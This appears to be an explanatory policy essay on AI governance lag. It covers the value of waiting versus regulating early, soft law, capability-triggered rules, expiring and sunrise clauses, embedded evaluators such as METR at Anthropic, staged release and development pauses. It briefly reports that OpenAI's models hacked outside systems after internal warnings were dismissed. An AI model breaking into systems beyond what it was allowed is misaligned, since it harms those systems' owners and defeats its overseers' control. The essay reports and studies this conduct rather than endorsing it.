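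An invented example shows why waiting can be valuable. Suppose a rule would cost companies $4 million a year for ten years. There is a 50% chance the technology does $10 million of harm a year, all of which the rule would prevent, and a 50% chance it does none. After two years, everyone will know whether the technology is harmful. The table gives the rule's net gain in millions of dollars. The last column keeps the total possible harm at $100 million but puts half of it in the first two years.

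| Regulator's choice | If harmful | If harmless | Average | Average if half the harm comes early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | +60 | −40 | +10 | +10 |
| Wait two years, then decide | +48 | 0 | +24 | +9 |
| Rule now, expiring after two years unless renewed | +60 | −8 | +26 | +26 |

A permanent rule produces an average gain of $10 million, but waiting is worth more than twice as much if harm comes at a steady rate. By waiting, the regulator risks two years of harm but avoids $40 million in unnecessary costs if the technology turns out to be harmless.

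The American legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that real statutes resemble the permanent rule, because a new statute changes business models and creates groups with an interest in keeping it, so even a badly designed law tends to survive. A large market can also spread its mistakes. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and manufacturers everywhere used flame retardants whose health harms people understood only later.

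Narayanan and Kapoor have a related objection to laws against catastrophes from far more capable AI. They expect any such law passed today to aim at the wrong targets, according to Paul Ohm's (2026) review of their work in Jotwell, an online law journal. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Ohm notes that they have in mind broad safety bills such as California's vetoed SB 1047 and do not object to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

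### The case for acting early

Waiting loses its advantage when harm comes quickly. In the last column of the table, waiting is worth $9 million on average, slightly less than the permanent rule. If nearly all the harm came in the first two years, the regulator would have almost nothing left to prevent by the time it knew enough to decide.

The example also assumes that a rule takes effect as soon as the regulator wants it. Suppose instead that passing a law takes five years and that harm comes at a steady rate. A regulator who waits two years before starting has a rule in force for only three of the ten years, which is worth $9 million on average. One who starts drafting now, and drops the draft if the technology proves harmless, gains $15 million on average, less the cost of drafting. The option argument is therefore a reason to delay imposing a rule, but it gives regulators little reason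 to put off drafting it.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing this research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports this reasoning in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that without such groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

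Those who favour waiting can reasonably reply that general law already covers many harms. Dickinson and Frazier add that each court case brings out facts that no legislator could have known in advance. They accept that courts are slow, but think slowness is better than making mistakes permanent. They would allow narrow, temporary statutes where real gaps appear.

Liability is much weaker against harms that no court can repair, or against a criminal who has downloaded a model and cannot pay damages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulation as well as liability, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approvingly quotes him on this point. Such rules would bind Anthropic, and Amodei says others have accused the company of seeking rules that suit it.

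The two sides also disagree about how regulators will learn of a danger. Rinehart thinks that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But much of the evidence is inside companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, regulators would not have learned what the company already knew by waiting longer. The case for waiting depends on regulators learning more over time, and a rule that makes companies report such warnings speeds up that learning and does little harm if the technology proves safe.

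### Ways to shorten the lag

**Voluntary standards and codes.** Soft law consists of guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts don't directly enforce. The legal scholar Gary Marchant recommends it as the most practical answer to the pacing problem in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021). He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. The better ones had credible indirect enforcement and seemed legitimate to the people they covered. Marchant's model is stem cell research, where leading journals publish work only from scientists who follow agreed standards.

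The largest recent test is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies should set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

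Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies competing for customers and investors can police themselves, and notes that Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. The accord also lacks anything like the journals' power to reject a paper. The threat of fines under the AI Act gives companies a stronger incentive to follow the EU's Code of Practice.

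Regulators act fastest with powers already delegated to them, as the American ruling on AI voices showed. The executive can also act abruptly. Parekh (2026) mentions in the newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI* that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress give the government power to block public releases and internal uses of dangerous models, under a defined procedure that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supports the power but expects the decisions to be contested even with such a procedure, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Delegation also requires staff, and Dickinson and Frazier warn that a law that requires audits without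 funding people who can evaluate them produces only the appearance of oversight.

Legislators can pass a law whose duties begin only when a measurement crosses a set threshold, so that the slow work of passing it is done before the need arises. For example, under the trading halts that American regulators introduced in 2010, a price change of 10% within five minutes stopped trading in a share without any official having to decide.

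Lawmakers have mostly used the computing power needed to train AI models to decide which ones to regulate. Dickinson and Frazier object that as computing grows, a fixed threshold will cover many more models than lawmakers intended, and that computing power may be a poor guide to harm. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a trigger based on capability. A family of models would come under the rule once one version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. The developer could then use the new version only for safety testing during a fixed waiting period, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90. An outside auditor would record a digital fingerprint of the model to establish when the period began, and could allow early use in an emergency.

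The proposal is untested, and capability is harder to measure than a share price. Developers run many of the tests themselves and would benefit from scoring just below the threshold, so annawang would penalise any developer who wrongly claimed that a model was not covered.

In the example above, the rule that expires after two years does better than either alternative. That result depends on regulators learning as much with the rule in force as without it, and on legislators letting a useless rule lapse. Dickinson and Frazier recommend expiry dates and compulsory reviews but expect few American legislators to adopt them, because voters reward visible action. Expiry dates can also fail because legislators later remove them. In 2001 Congress put them on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 permanent.

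Dickinson and Frazier also recommend "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until a condition is met, such as a regulator having the expertise to enforce it. A sunrise clause might have suited the EU's high-risk rules, which lawmakers postponed partly because technical standards were late. But companies have employees on standards committees, and a rule that cannot start without a standard would give those employees a reason to work slowly.

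Placing outside evaluators inside laboratories can shorten the first stage of governance lag, recognising the problem. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

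METR's first major result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they should not rely on METR as a check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot ask them to leave. A law that guaranteed evaluators access would remove Gyges's objection about authority, but not the objections about staffing and social ties.

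### Ways to gain time

In a staged release, a developer starts by giving a model to a few users or by releasing a weaker version. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave selected organisations a lead of about two months. The benefit lasts only until somebody else offers the same capability, and it depends on the selected organisations using their lead to fix their systems.

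**Preparing society.** Bernardi and colleagues (2024) first set out this approach in full in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that controlling who develops a capability becomes harder as more developers can afford to build it, and that such controls also block beneficial uses. They therefore proposed reducing the harm that a capability does at a given level of diffusion, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. For an attack on a hospital, this could mean prosecuting people who sell hacking services, repairing the hospital's software, and restoring patient records from backups.

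The idea has since reached AI companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Ohm agrees with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but thinks they rely too much on resilience and should do more about the few investors and companies that profit from AI.

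**Slowing development.** Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to projects that include alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A commenter on that post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders cannot easily check.

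Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of its length, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to develop better ones, has a larger effect because it repeats with every new model. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that an agency could lengthen.

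| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One delay of six weeks to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
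| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives the second set of estimates. It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets are not independent, and both assume that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait gains only months because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The gain is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei (2026) hoped for in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The four months gained would have been enough for China's rules on generative AI, but not for SB 53.

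Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer inadequate because he wants companies to stop. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so America could slow down alone for roughly that long before losing its lead.

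One company slowing down alone can shorten the adaptation buffer. If its rivals keep going, they reach a dangerous capability on the same date as before, and defenders lose the weeks when only the careful company would have had it. If rivals learn by copying the leader's models, however, they are delayed too. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that pacing must be predictable and verifiable, and companies must use the extra time to build serious preventive controls.

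### Which measure suits which effect

| Measure | Suits | Suits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary codes | Isolating hacking tests, since break-ins embarrass the developer too | Companion chatbots, where safer design may reduce profits |
| Agencies' existing powers | Unsafe automated decisions in hospitals and lending | Break-ins during tests, if the law exempts research |
| Capability triggers | Hacking and biological weapons | Job losses, which depend on use more than on capability |
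| Expiring rules | Emotional dependence on companion chatbots, already common but poorly understood | Dangers that legislators would need to keep controlling for decades |
| Outside evaluators | Faster AI research, which outsiders cannot otherwise see | Misuse of models that criminals have already downloaded |
| Staged release | Hacking, because defenders can use the same model | Harms that defenders cannot repair in advance |
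| Preparing society | Hacking and biological attacks once many people have the capability | Sudden advances that leave months to prepare |
| Slowing development | Faster AI research, if all the leading companies take part | Productivity and job losses, which organisations already delay |

Waiting to impose rules is most defensible for job losses. They depend on organisations using AI deeply, which has grown slowly, and regulators can track them in employment statistics. Governments can still prepare their response now. American law already extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. Congress could write a similar rule that provides retraining or income support for particular occupations only if employment in them falls by a stated amount. This would cost almost nothing if the losses never came.
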